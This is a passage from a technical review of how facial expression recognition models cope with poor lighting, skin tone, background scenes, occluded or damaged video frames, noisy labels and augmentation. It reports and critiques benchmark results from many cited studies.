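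A near-infrared camera usually has its own lamp, whose light people can't see. The lamp lights the face steadily from the front whatever the room lighting, though sunlight also contains near-infrared and can overwhelm the lamp. A thermal camera instead records the heat that the skin gives off. A model trained on ordinary photographs may do badly on either kind of image, and training data is limited. *Multi-Energy Guided Image Translation with Stochastic Differential Equations* (2023) found only two datasets showing expressions in both visible and near-infrared light, both from laboratories.

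Using landmarks can avoid the difference between cameras, because the position of a mouth corner contains no shading. *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Sequential Facial Expression Analysis Using Geometric Features* (2025) tested a landmark model on both kinds of Oulu-CASIA frame without extra correction for light. Such a model still needs a program that can find the landmarks in the dark.

Event cameras avoid long exposures because each pixel records only changes in brightness. *CS3D* (2025) reports a live demonstration in which an event camera kept working in dim light where an ordinary camera struggled to capture the face. A flickering lamp could be a problem for an event camera because it changes the brightness at every pixel at once.

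Developers can also correct the lighting in ordinary video before the model runs. Georgiou and colleagues describe methods that widen the range of pixel values across the whole face, and others that do so separately within small tiles to recover detail in shadows. Both amplify the noise in a dark region along with the detail.

### Light and skin tone

In the reflection model, darker skin has a lower ρ, which shrinks the differences between pixels under the same lamp. If the fold beside the mouth gives pixel values of 141 and 52 on one face, it gives 47 and 17 on skin with a third of the reflectance. Cutting the light to a fifth reduces the gap to 18 levels on the first face and 6 on the second, before noise is added. Dim light should therefore harm predictions for darker faces more. This is inferred from physics, and nobody appears to have tested it on an affect model by varying light and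 skin tone separately.

Existing studies compare skin tones in web photographs, where the light is unknown. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) ran two expression models on FairFace, which has similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups, as judged by annotators. Among faces that the models classified as showing a negative emotion, 23.4% of those labelled White were smiling, compared with 33% of those labelled Black and 37.7% of those labelled Southeast Asian. Neutral faces made up 32.7% of the negative predictions for White faces and 51.2% for Black faces.

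These percentages also depend on how often each group smiles in the photographs, so they aren't error rates. If 80% of one group's pictures showed smiles and 60% of another's did, a larger share of even an unbiased model's mistakes would involve smiling faces in the first group. The pattern across smiling and neutral faces is still hard to dismiss. Training data may contribute, since only 4% of the pictures that Khan and Stinson sampled from AffectNet and RAF-DB showed the darkest skin tones.

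Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, found a gap of up to 0.08 in F1 between skin-tone groups on AffectNet. The dark group had only 52 of the 2,864 test images, or about six per emotion, so one or two faces could change a result for a single emotion considerably. The more general problem is that light distorts the measure of skin tone itself. A common measure is the individual typology angle,

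ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*] × 180/π

where L* is the lightness of the skin in the picture, from 0 to 100, and b* is its position between blue and yellow. Cabanas and colleagues count an angle above 55 degrees as light, 30 to 55 as medium and below 30 as dark. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45 degrees. With a third less light, L* falls to about 55 and b* to about 13, the angle drops to 21 degrees, and the same person moves from the medium group to the dark one. Some of the apparent effect of skin tone may then be an effect of poor light, or the other way round. Cabanas and colleagues add hue to the measure, which makes the groups more consistent, but they acknowledge that it remains sensitive to lighting.

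Cheong and colleagues suggest that their brightness test could also show how models react to small differences in pigmentation. It is a weak test of this, because lowering the brightness darkens the teeth, the whites of the eyes and the background along with the skin. Faces rendered from Stratou and colleagues' scans would allow a better test, because the scans store reflectance separately from shape. A researcher could darken only the skin, keep the expression fixed, and then move or dim the light.

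## Does the setting behind the face help or mislead the model?

Giving a model the scene as well as the face usually raises its benchmark score by a few points. Some of that gain can come from the model learning which places go with which labels. When the background is unrelated to the person's state, a model given the full frame can do worse than one given only the face.

### Face crop or full frame

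A tight face crop removes background clutter and most bystanders, but it also removes possible cues to emotion, such as slumped shoulders or a funeral setting. The full frame keeps all of this but shows the face in less detail. If a network takes images 224 pixels high, a face that fills a fifth of the frame's height is only about 45 pixels high after resizing. A lip corner that moves 6 pixels in a 224-pixel face crop moves only about 1 pixel in the resized frame.

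Two-stream networks use both inputs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Networks*, built one called CAER-Net. One branch receives the face crop, and the other receives the full frame with the face hidden, so that it has to learn from something else. The network then computes a weight for each branch and joins the two sets of features:

x = [a · x(face), b · x(scene)], with a + b = 1

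The weights change from clip to clip, so a clear face can count for more than a covered one.

### The case for the scene

Lee and colleagues tested CAER-Net on CAER, a set of 13,201 clips from 79 television shows. The face branch alone scored 74.13%, and the face and scene branches together scored 77.04%. The labels favour models that use the scene, because the annotators watched whole clips with the sound on and so based their judgements on information that a face-only model never receives.

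People also rely on the situation, but mainly when the face shows little. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (Han and Gratch, 2025) used 100 seven-second videos of players learning the result of a game in which each could share or steal a pot of lottery tickets. Some annotators saw only the face, some read only a description of the result, and some had both. Among the one-third of videos with the most facial movement, 82% of the judgements made with both were closer to the face-only judgement than to the description-only one. Among the one-third with the least, face and situation influenced the judgements about equally.

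Han and Gratch built this into a formula for the probability of emotion e given face f and situation c:

P(e | c, f) ∝ P(e | f)^w · P(e | c)^(1−w) / P(e)

The weight w rises from 0.5 to 1 as the face becomes more expressive. The new formula raised the correlation with people's valence ratings to 0.870, from 0.743 with an older formula that has no exponents. Part of the improvement may come from the new exponents adding up to 1 instead of 2, which makes the probabilities less extreme even when w is 0.5. The "situation" was a short text about the game, which is far cleaner than the pixels behind a face.

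In ordinary video, how much the scene helps depends on how good the face model already is. In *FERV39k*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained five kinds of network on their dataset, with and without a second branch for the scene. Each cell gives WAR, then UAR, in percent.

| Network | Face only | Face and scene | Gain in WAR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 31.69 / 22.68 | 41.77 / 30.72 | 10.1 |
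| 3D-R18 | 37.57 / 26.67 | 42.28 / 30.55 | 4.7 |
| I3D | 38.78 / 30.17 | 41.30 / 31.01 | 2.5 |
| VGG13-LSTM | 43.37 / 32.41 | 44.54 / 32.79 | 1.2 |
| R18-LSTM | 42.59 / 30.92 | 43.20 / 31.28 | 0.6 |

Adding scene frames raised the two best face models' WAR by about a point or less and their UAR by under half a point. The scene frames apparently still included the face, so some of the larger gains in weaker networks may come from giving them a second copy of it.

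In tests on *VEATIC* (2023), a video dataset with valence and arousal ratings, a model trained on full frames did worse when given only the person or only the surroundings, even after further training on these partial frames.

### People filming themselves at home

The recordings in the BAH dataset are closer to what a health app would capture from its users. *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,427 videos, averaging 27 seconds, of 300 people recruited across nine Canadian provinces. An avatar on a website asked each person up to seven questions, such as what they had been putting off, and they answered on their own device. Picture and sound quality vary a lot, and some recordings include movement or conversation in the background.

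Three trained annotators marked when a person seemed ambivalent or hesitant, based on the face, voice, words and body, including cues such as looking away or shifting in the seat. Cropping to the face discards most of the body cues, so one might expect the full frame to give better results. The team trained a small network five times on each kind of input and reported the mean and standard deviation on the test videos.

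| Input | Average F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped face | 0.5028 ± 0.0078 | 0.1923 ± 0.0054 |
| Full frame | 0.4781 ± 0.0209 | 0.1774 ± 0.0063 |
| Head pose | 0.4321 ± 0.0213 | 0.1915 ± 0.0021 |

The crop had the best average F1 (also called macro F1) and varied least between training runs. González-González and colleagues suspect that noisy backgrounds hurt the full-frame version, and they suggest cutting out the body alone. They didn't test that explanation, and the full-frame version could also have scored lower because the face is smaller in it.

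None of the three inputs worked well. A program that never reports hesitancy scores 0.4459 on average F1, which beats head pose and comes close to the full frame. About 19.6% of the test frames are hesitant, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.196, slightly higher than all three inputs achieved. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that a home background didn't help this network, but weak evidence about crops and full frames in general. In a separate comparison, the transcript was more useful than the face, with an average F1 of 0.5497 for text alone and 0.5165 for the face alone.

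### When the place predicts the label

A model trained on pictures in which hospital patients mostly look sad can learn to output "sad" for any patient, including one who has just had good news. Researchers call this context bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective*, looked for it in EMOTIC, a set of photographs of people in everyday scenes, labeled with 26 emotion categories. They used a scene classifier to sort the pictures by place and computed, for each type of place c,

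H(Y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c)

where y is either "happy" or "not happy". The value is zero when the annotators labeled everyone in that type of place happy, or nobody. About 45% of the places they examined for happiness had a value of zero, and about 40% of those for anger. Some of these zeros are probably accidents of small numbers, since a place that appears in only one picture always scores zero. Yang and colleagues also point out that annotators may themselves be readier to see positive emotion in, say, a green park, in which case the bias is already in the labels.

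The same researchers later trained a network on the scene alone, with the person blacked out. It still reached 62.87% accuracy on CAER-S, a set of about 70,000 still pictures taken from the CAER clips, in seven emotion classes.

Overlap between training and test data can explain at least part of the gain from using the scene. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Global-Local Attention for Emotion Recognition*, found that many training and test pictures in CAER-S come from the same video and look very similar. Pictures from one video share a label, so a network can predict the label by recognising the background. Le and colleagues made a new version, NCAER-S, in which no video supplies both training and test pictures. Most later papers still report scores on the original CAER-S, and those scores probably overstate how well any model with a scene branch would do on new footage.

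### Subtracting the scene

Yang and colleagues' first remedy, CCIM, sorts the training backgrounds into typical scenes z and averages the prediction over them:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σz P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Each typical scene counts according to how common it is in the dataset, whichever scene the person is actually in. Their second remedy, CLEF, comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing*. It leaves an existing model in place and adds a branch that receives only the scene, with the target person blacked out. For each emotion, the branch gives a score Y(c) and the existing model, which receives both person and scene, gives a score Y(e). CLEF combines them as

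combined = log σ(Y(c) + Y(e))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then calculates what the result would have been without the existing model, by replacing Y(e) with a constant that is the same for every picture. The difference between the two results is the final score.

The invented numbers below show the effect for a smiling patient in a hospital, with the constant set to zero.

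| Step | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Scene branch, Y(c) | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Existing model, Y(e) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Combined score | −0.69 | −0.04 |
| Combined score with Y(e) replaced by 0 | −1.31 | −0.13 |
| Difference | 0.62 | 0.09 |

The existing model's score and the combined score are both highest for "sad", but the difference is highest for "happy" because the hospital alone produces most of the score for "sad". The correction can also overshoot. If the existing model scored a patient at 0.5 for happy and 1.5 for sad, the final answer would still be "happy", whereas scores of 0 and 3 would change it to "sad". In a place that the model associates with sadness, CLEF therefore outputs "sad" only when the evidence is strong, even for patients who are sad.

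CLEF improved all five models that Yang and colleagues tried. The EMOTIC scores are mean average precision over the 26 emotions. Both columns are in percent.

| Model | EMOTIC, without and with CLEF | CAER-S accuracy, without and with CLEF |
|---|---|---|
| EMOT-Net | 27.93 → 31.67 | 74.51 → 77.03 |
| CAER-Net | 23.85 → 27.44 | 73.47 → 75.86 |
| GNN-CNN | 28.16 → 32.18 | 77.21 → 79.53 |
| CD-Net | 28.87 → 32.51 | 85.33 → 88.41 |
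| EmotiCon | 35.28 → 38.05 | 88.65 → 90.62 |

The gains run from 2.77 to 4.02 points on EMOTIC and from 1.97 to 3.08 on CAER-S. Removing the scene branch from CD-Net and EmotiCon eliminated nearly all of the gain, which suggests that the gain comes from that branch. But the improvement on EMOTIC is uneven across categories. Anticipation alone rose by 29 to 37 points and accounts for roughly 30% to 45% of each model's total gain. Excitement got worse in all five models, and surprise in four.

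A higher score on these datasets is also a questionable test of debiasing. The training and test pictures come from the same collections, so a place associated with happiness in training is usually associated with it in the test as well, and relying on the place should often raise the score. A more direct test would put the same person in front of different backgrounds and count how often the prediction changes. Published results of that kind are hard to find.

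### Correcting the scene before joining it to the face

Devi, Bohi and Kumar (2025) argue in *AGCD-Net* that CLEF makes its correction too late, after the model has mixed face and scene. Their network first passes the scene features through a learned transformation meant to suppress misleading patterns. It treats the difference between the original and transformed features as the bias, and subtracts a share of it that depends on the face before adding the face and scene together.

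AGCD-Net scored 90.65% on CAER-S and 90.27% without its correction module, a difference of about 53 pictures in a test set of roughly 14,000. The plain backbone scored 88.84%, well ahead of the older models that Devi and colleagues list, so most of AGCD-Net's lead over them comes from the backbone. When they added the module to the still-image version of CAER-Net, it reached 76.03%, compared with 75.86% for CLEF and 74.81% for CCIM.

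The design is also a problem because the transformation learns mainly by reducing classification errors on the training pictures. If hospitals really are associated with sadness in those pictures, that objective does little to remove the association. The module may be a useful extra layer without removing much bias.

In *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, Abbas, Umair and Hameed (June 2026) tested simplified versions of CCIM and CLEF against a plain baseline. The baseline has one branch for the person's body and one for the full picture, which uses CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text. On EMOTIC, the baseline scored 34.52%. CCIM lowered the score to 34.04%, CLEF to 34.42%, and changing the training to favour rare emotions to 34.46%.

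Abbas and colleagues note that they didn't reproduce the original CCIM and CLEF, used only one dataset, and didn't repeat the training runs, so a gap of a tenth of a point could be chance. They suggest that CLIP's description of the scene overlaps with what the model needs, so subtracting part of it also removes useful information. The study doesn't refute CLEF's gains on older networks, but it gives developers who start from a strong pretrained scene encoder a reason to test the plain version first. The plain version's lead over EMOT-Net, an older network with the same two inputs, was also larger than the gain CLEF gave EMOT-Net, although the two studies differ in much besides the scene encoder.

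### Other people's faces

A second face can help or mislead the model. If everyone around a person is laughing, that person is probably having a good time, but if the model attributes a friend's laugh to the wrong face, no scene correction will fix the error. Such errors may partly explain the low scores on Occlu-FER, which includes pictures with a second face.

The simplest defence is to choose one face per frame. Sun and Gao keep the largest face, and González-González and colleagues keep the one with the highest detection score, but either can be a bystander's. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem in CAER by removing group shots, so scores on CAER are weak evidence of how well a model works in crowded rooms. They also removed shots in which their software found no face.

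Le and colleagues' network encodes the scene once, then uses each person's face to decide how much weight to give each region, so two people in the same frame can get different readings. By contrast, CLEF blacks out only the target person, which leaves everyone else in its scene branch. Its subtraction will discount some of what their faces contribute, whether or not that contribution is useful.

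Semerikov and Shamoi (2026), in *Event-Level Emotion Recognition in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis*, ran a face detector and an expression classifier on 1,658 photographs of an indoor climbing event and averaged the probabilities over all the faces. Failures came mainly from very small faces, extreme head angles and heavy occlusion. The average probability of "neutral" stayed between 0.50 and 0.58 across the four parts of the event, which they take as a sign of robustness.

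Steady averages can also come from a consistent error, such as calling every blurred face neutral. Averaging over many faces cancels only random mistakes, and nobody had labeled the true expressions in these pictures. The researchers describe the mood as mildly positive, yet average sadness was at least 0.15 in every part of the event, while average happiness never rose above 0.085.

### From one kind of scene to another

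FERV39k allows the clearest test of a change of setting. Wang and colleagues sorted its clips into four scenarios: daily life, shows with little interaction (such as speeches and talk shows), activities with more interaction (such as interviews and contests), and anomalies (such as war and terror). They trained a network on the faces from one scenario at a time and tested it on all four. The figures are WAR, in percent.

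| Trained on | Tested on daily life | Tested on shows | Tested on activities | Tested on anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 37.69 | 29.98 | 31.15 | 24.27 |
| Shows | 27.04 | 40.50 | 31.78 | 24.62 |
| Activities | 28.57 | 31.39 | 39.72 | 27.75 |
| Anomalies | 26.29 | 23.30 | 23.85 | 31.62 |

The network averaged 37.4% on the scenario it had trained on and 27.5% on the others. UAR fell from 25.7% to 19.8%, where guessing would give 14.3%. The network received only face crops, so cropping out the background doesn't protect a model from a change of setting. Light, camera distance and the strength of the expressions also change with the place.

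Some of the drop may come from how the clips were split rather than from the scenes. Wang and colleagues cut about 39,000 clips from 4,000 videos and split the clips at random, so training and test clips from the same scenario may share a source video, as in CAER-S. Training on all four scenarios together raised the score on anomalies from 31.62% to 38.01%, but it also used about four times as many clips.

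Comparing scenes is even less straightforward. Averaged over all the networks, WAR was 52.1% on clips of experiments and 33.8% on clips of terror, but UAR was almost the same, at 28.6% and 28.7%. The 18-point gap in WAR therefore probably reflects the mix of expressions in each scene rather than a difference in difficulty. *A Survey on Facial Expression Recognition of Static and Dynamic Emotions* (2024) attributes FERV39k's low scores to its size and variety of scenes, but the mix of expressions may also contribute.

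There doesn't appear to be a clean comparison of indoor and outdoor recordings. FERV39k groups its scenes by what people are doing, and a contest or an argument can happen in either place. AFEW-VA, a set of 600 film clips described in *Emotion Recognition from the perspective of Activity Recognition* (2024), contains both kinds but doesn't separate them. Georgiou and colleagues sort the benchmarks for unconstrained recordings by what the model has to predict rather than by setting. A fair test would require filming the same people doing the same things indoors and outdoors, then scoring the model separately on each setting with the same mix of expressions.

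## Can clear frames make up for bad ones?

Clear frames can make up for bad ones when the expression is also visible in the clear frames. If a hand passes over a face that keeps smiling, the other frames contain enough information to correct errors from the covered ones. But if the person covers their mouth when they laugh, giving more weight to the clear frames makes the prediction worse. On the usual benchmarks, better ways of combining frames add roughly one to three points of accuracy. No expression benchmark yet measures how many damaged frames a clip model can tolerate.

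### Sixteen frames, four of them covered

Suppose a model samples 16 frames of a smiling person, and a hand covers the mouth in four of them. The 12 clear frames each score 0.8 for "happy" and the four covered frames score 0.1. The plain average is

(12 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) / 16 = 0.625

A quality measure, such as the face detector's confidence, could give each covered frame a weight of 0.2 and each clear frame a weight of 1. The score then rises to

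(12 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.1) / (12 + 0.2 × 4) ≈ 0.76

Now suppose the smile happens behind the hand. The covered frames score 0.6 because the raised cheeks are still visible, and the clear frames before and after the smile score 0.1. The plain average is 0.225, and the same weighting lowers it to about 0.13.

Quality weighting always pulls the clip's score towards the score of the clear frames, so it helps only if the damage is unrelated to the expression. Often it is related, because people cover their mouths when they laugh or gasp, turn away when they cry, and blur the picture when they throw their heads back. The landmark programs that Belmonte and colleagues tested were least accurate around the peak of an expression, so a quality score based on landmarks could be lowest in the frames that matter most. If sunglasses cover the eyes in every frame, every frame gets the same weight and the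 result is the plain average.

A model could instead keep only the highest-scoring frame, which gives 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. But then a single misread frame can decide the answer. If the hand makes one covered frame score 0.9 for "disgust", the model labels the clip "disgust" even though 12 clear frames show a smile.

Averaging protects against such accidents, though less than the number of frames suggests. If each frame's score has a random error of size σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the 16-frame average is

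σ √[(1 + 15ρ) / 16]

If each frame's error has standard deviation σ, averaging 16 frames reduces it to 0.25σ when the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.73σ when each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Neighbouring frames share the same shadow and the same bad crop, so sampling more of them adds little.

### Learned weights and memory

Most clip models have no separate measure of frame quality. The attention layers that weight the frames, and the recurrent layers that process them in order, learn what to emphasise from the clip labels alone. In principle, they could learn to emphasise a laugh even when it is half covered.

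The measured gains over simpler pooling are modest. In *Rethinking the Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced plain averaging with a combination of recurrent and attention layers, which raised WAR on DFEW from 68.23% to 69.25% and UAR from 55.44% to 56.10%. Jung, Kong and Lee (2025), in *Text-guided Weakly Supervised Framework for Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, found a larger gain with a model built on CLIP. It scored 69.14% without any layers connecting the frames and 71.62% with two shallow ones, one for short stretches and one for the whole clip. With seven layers of each kind, the score fell to 70.92%. They attribute the drop to overfitting, because the decisive moments in these clips are short and leave a deep network little more to learn about timing.

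### One label for the whole clip

A clip labelled "happy" may show a neutral face for most of its length. *NR-DFERNet* (Li, Sui and colleagues, 2022) treats the off-target frames as noise and adds a filter to keep an emotional clip from being classified as neutral when most of its frames are neutral. Wang and colleagues object that the frames are fine and that the problem is the label, which doesn't identify the part of the clip it describes.

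They use multiple-instance learning, which treats the clip as a bag of pieces, called instances. In its classic form the bag is positive if at least one instance is:

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

Researchers had already applied the idea to pain. A recording may have a single pain label even though only a few seconds show pain, and *Deep Weakly-Supervised Domain Adaptation for Pain Localization in Videos* (2019) describes training on such labels to find those seconds.

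Wang and colleagues' model, M3DFEL, doesn't take the maximum. It learns how to combine the instances, which avoids handing the decision to one misread frame. It also cuts the 16 sampled frames into short runs, because a mouth caught in the middle of a word can look like an expression in a still but not in a sequence. The team varied the length of the runs on DFEW:

| Instances per clip | Frames in each | WAR (%) | UAR (%) |
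|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 68.04 | 55.36 |
| 2 | 8 | 68.55 | 55.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 69.25 | 56.10 |
| 8 | 2 | 68.24 | 55.32 |
| 16 | 1 | 66.36 | 53.56 |

Single frames did worst, although that version also needed a different backbone, which may account for part of the gap.

Wang and colleagues found that most of M3DFEL's mistakes came from classification rather than from combining the frames. The model would correctly ignore the neutral frames that made up most of a video, then classify a frightened face as surprised. No pooling rule can correct an error that the model makes in every informative frame.

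### Hard clips and wrong labels

A common defence against mislabelled training data is to ignore the examples with the largest loss, the penalty a model receives for wrong answers. In expression video, however, dim or turned faces also produce a large loss, and a robust model needs to learn from those clips. *Robust Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Liu, Wang and Shen, 2025) showed that the size of the loss is a poor guide to how much weight a clip should get. On DFEW, ordinary training gave a weighted average recall (WAR) of 69.03%, compared with 68.63% when high-loss clips got less weight and 68.83% when they got more.

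The RDFER method measures how consistent a model's predictions are within each video. It splits the video into four short clips, classifies each one, and calculates agreement as the share of clips given the most common label. For example, predictions of neutral, surprise, happy and happy give an agreement of 0.5. RDFER treats the 20% of videos with the lowest agreement as hard and multiplies their loss by 1.5 during training. It treats the 10% that combine high agreement with a high loss as probably mislabelled and skips them. Together, the two rules raised WAR by 0.70 points and UAR by 0.90.

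Agreement is also a good sign that a prediction is reliable. On one DFEW fold of 2,341 videos, accuracy was 79% when all four pieces agreed, 53% when three did and 38% when two did. Agreement can be computed without labels, so a working system could use it to flag doubtful clips.

The rule for skipping suspect videos fails on fear. All four pieces agreed on 54% of the fearful videos, but only 24% of those answers were right. The rule can't distinguish a mislabelled video from a correctly labelled fearful one that the model consistently calls surprised, so it may discard examples that the model badly needs. Skipping the suspect videos still raised overall UAR from 56.03% to 56.59%, but RDFER recognised only 0.69% of disgusted videos.

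RDFER gained more from choosing frames than from reweighting the loss. A small network scans 16 evenly spaced frames and estimates where the main expression lies and how closely to sample around it. The main network then takes its frames from that stretch. Removing this step lowered WAR by 1.57 points. Evenly spaced frames catch the half-second smile in a six-second clip only once or twice, so sampling more closely around it could supply many more useful frames. But if a hand hides the smile during the scan, the small network may direct the main one to the wrong part of the clip.

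### Training for unusual clips

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the most common kind of video has the most influence. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss on the worst of many plausible mixtures of the data:

min over θ of [ max over Q of E_Q(loss) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and Q for a possible mixture of clips. Cui and colleagues apply an approximation of this idea in a model called HDF, which has two main parts.

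One part adjusts the features. For each frame, it measures how far the frame's features lie from the average of the clip, so that the network can learn to play down frames that drift. A parallel branch splits the features into coarse and fine detail and deliberately disturbs them during training, to imitate differences in style, light and picture quality. The frame weighting is gentle, because each frame's features x become

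x′ = x (1 + σ(a))

where a is the frame's attention score and σ(a), as in CLEF, lies between 0 and 1. The multiplier therefore always lies between 1 and 2, and the worst frame keeps at least half the weight of the best. If such weights acted directly on the scores in the 16-frame example, they could raise 0.625 to at most 0.70, and they could lower 0.225 only to about 0.17.

Cui and colleagues add a term for the change between neighbouring frames to keep the model from suppressing real changes of expression. But the published formula subtracts this term, so a sudden change lowers a frame's initial score, and any protection against suppression has to come from later layers.

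The other part changes the training objective by combining the usual classification loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls clips with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. The weights of the classification and contrastive losses are proportional to g/(g + 1) and 1/(g + 1), where g measures how steeply the loss changes. Before any fixed scaling, classification gets 75% of the weight on a difficult batch with g at 3, and 33% with g at 0.5.

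On one fold of DFEW, the plain network had a WAR of 68.62%. The feature part alone raised it to 69.73%, the new training objective alone to 71.79%, and both together to 73.24%. With the new objective, frame weighting alone added 0.94 points. Most of HDF's gain therefore comes from the training objective, and much less from giving clear frames more weight.

| Method | Backbone | DFEW, WAR / UAR (%) | FERV39k, WAR / UAR (%) |
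|---|---|---|---|
| M3DFEL | R3D18 | 69.25 / 56.10 | 47.67 / 35.94 |
| RDFER | ResNet50 with recurrent layers | 69.73 / 56.93 | 48.60 / 36.47 |
| HDF | X3D | 71.60 / 60.40 | 50.30 / 40.49 |

Most of HDF's lead in UAR over RDFER on DFEW comes from two rare classes. HDF recognised 12.41% of disgusted clips and 41.63% of fearful ones, against RDFER's 0.69% and 28.71%. The two models use different backbones, so the table doesn't isolate each method's contribution. Cui and colleagues also show heat maps for clips with dim light, covered faces and turned heads, in which HDF focuses on the visible, expressive parts of the face. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues measure accuracy under controlled damage to the video.

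### How much one frame can do

Jung and colleagues come closer to testing individual frames. Their model ranks 16 frames from each clip by how well they match a description of the emotion, and they classified DFEW clips using only the few best or the few worst frames.

| Frames used | WAR (%) | UAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 71.62 | 60.17 |
| Best one | 71.12 | 59.97 |
| Best two | 71.27 | 60.09 |
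| Worst one | 67.39 | 55.41 |
| Worst three | 69.63 | 58.00 |

One well-chosen frame did almost as well as the whole clip, and even the worst frame lost only about four points. This may not show that a few clear frames are enough, because the ranking appears to come after the layers that connect the frames. If so, the features of a "single" frame already contain information from the other 15. The model also ranked the frames itself, and none had been damaged for the test, so the worst one may have been a clear picture of a neutral face.

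Methods that rely on selected frames can perform worse when the wrong frames are selected. *Rethinking Key-frame-based Micro-expression Recognition* (2025) reports tests with deliberately misplaced key frames on micro-expressions, which are very brief and faint facial movements. Methods that use only the peak frame performed worse when the chosen frame missed the peak. Methods that measure movement from the start to the peak performed worse when the chosen start frame was too close to the peak. A model that used a longer range of frames handled both errors.

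### Sound and smoothing

When no frame shows the face clearly, the soundtrack may still help. Sun and Gao, whose recropped faces had already improved their scores in the tenth ABAW challenge, combined picture features v and sound features a through a learned gate:

h = g × v + (1 − g) × a

The network computes the weight g separately for each feature and each frame, so sound can count for more where there is little information in the picture. On the validation videos, macro F1 was 0.434 for the face alone, 0.290 for sound alone and 0.513 for the network that combined them. A simple linear classifier on the joined features reached 0.472, so the way of combining them mattered.

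Smoothing over 101 frames then raised the score to 0.537. A second ABAW system, described in *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (Savchenko and Tsypliakova, 2026), gained more from smoothing and less from sound.

| System | Face | Face and sound | Face, smoothed | Face and sound, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Gao | 0.434 | 0.513 | not reported | 0.537 |
| Savchenko and Tsypliakova | 0.414 | 0.431 | 0.449 | 0.460 |

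Savchenko and Tsypliakova blend the two predictions with the same fixed weight for every frame, which may explain the smaller gain from sound. The usefulness of sound also depends on what is being predicted. Their sound-only model had a concordance correlation of 0.244 for arousal and −0.011 for valence, so it found some information in the voice about how intense a feeling seemed but none about whether it was pleasant.

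Smoothing has the same weakness as quality weighting. At 30 frames a second, a 101-frame window lasts about 3.4 seconds, and a median largely ignores anything that fills less than half of it. It therefore removes a half-second smile as well as the effect of a hand that passes in one second. *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* (2026) reports that smoothing raised scores by up to 0.08 for valence and arousal and 0.11 for expressions but didn't improve action-unit detection, possibly because many action units last only a moment. Sun and Gao tried four window lengths at the testing stage and kept the one with the best score, so part of their narrow win may come from that choice.

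Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dealt with missing faces more directly in *Solution to the 10th ABAW Expression Recognition Challenge*. If no face is visible in a 64-frame window, their network sets the picture's contribution to the sound branch to zero and relies on the sound. In training, they blanked the picture features of a random share of samples. Blanking 10% of samples raised F1 from 0.476 to 0.503, blanking 15% gave 0.482, and blanking 20% gave 0.473, slightly worse than no blanking.

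They report one score for all the validation videos and none for just the stretches without a face, so the gain may have come from ordinary frames. Chumachenko, Iosifidis and Gabbouj (2022), in *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data*, found that the same kind of training helped both when sound or picture was missing and when both were present. They removed a whole stream or replaced it with noise, so their results don't show what happens when a quarter of the frames are bad.

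### Damaging a set share of frames

Expression studies that drop or damage a controlled share of frames are hard to find, but related fields have suitable designs. *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (2024) tests speech recognition from sound and video by removing video frames at set rates, in continuous segments, at intervals or for a whole utterance. For some tests, it first excludes recordings that already have missing frames, so that the total share missing is known exactly.

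*Reliable Egocentric Action Anticipation via Temporal Reliability Suppression and Compositional Graph Decoding* (2026) reports how models that predict the next action of a person wearing a head-mounted camera perform under six kinds of video damage. A standard model's accuracy fell from 33.6% to 9.4% on clips with masked frames. A system that judged the reliability of each frame, and had also trained on damaged clips, averaged 29.1% across the six kinds of damage, or 88% of its accuracy on clean video.

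Its frame weighting couldn't detect frozen video, because each repeated frame looks good on its own. Affect software could create the same problem if it fills gaps in face detection by repeating the last good crop. If a person turned away while smiling, the data would continue to show a smile, and each repeated frame would pass a quality check.

The effect of occlusion depends on which frames are hidden as well as how many. Suppose a smile appears in two neighbouring frames out of 16, away from either end of the clip. If a test hides four frames at random, it hides both smiling frames about 5% of the time. If it hides four frames in a row, as a real hand would, it hides both about 23% of the time. If the person covers their mouth because they are smiling, both are hidden nearly every time. A test on expression video would need all three kinds of occlusion, with the same number of hidden frames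 in each.

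## Does training on damaged images help?

Training on damaged images helps a model a lot with the same kind of damage, but usually only a little with real hands, masks and headsets. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary faces unless the training includes a safeguard against this. For lighting changes, the most direct results come from work on animation and face identification.

### Why it should work, and where it stops

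Augmentation minimises the average loss over a set of alterations T as well as over the training pictures:

min over θ of E[ loss(f(T(x)), y) ]

where x is a picture, y is its label and f is the model with parameters θ. The same smile now appears uncovered, behind a patch and in dim light, always with the label "happy", so reacting to the patch only increases the loss. All of this happens during training, so the finished model runs no slower.

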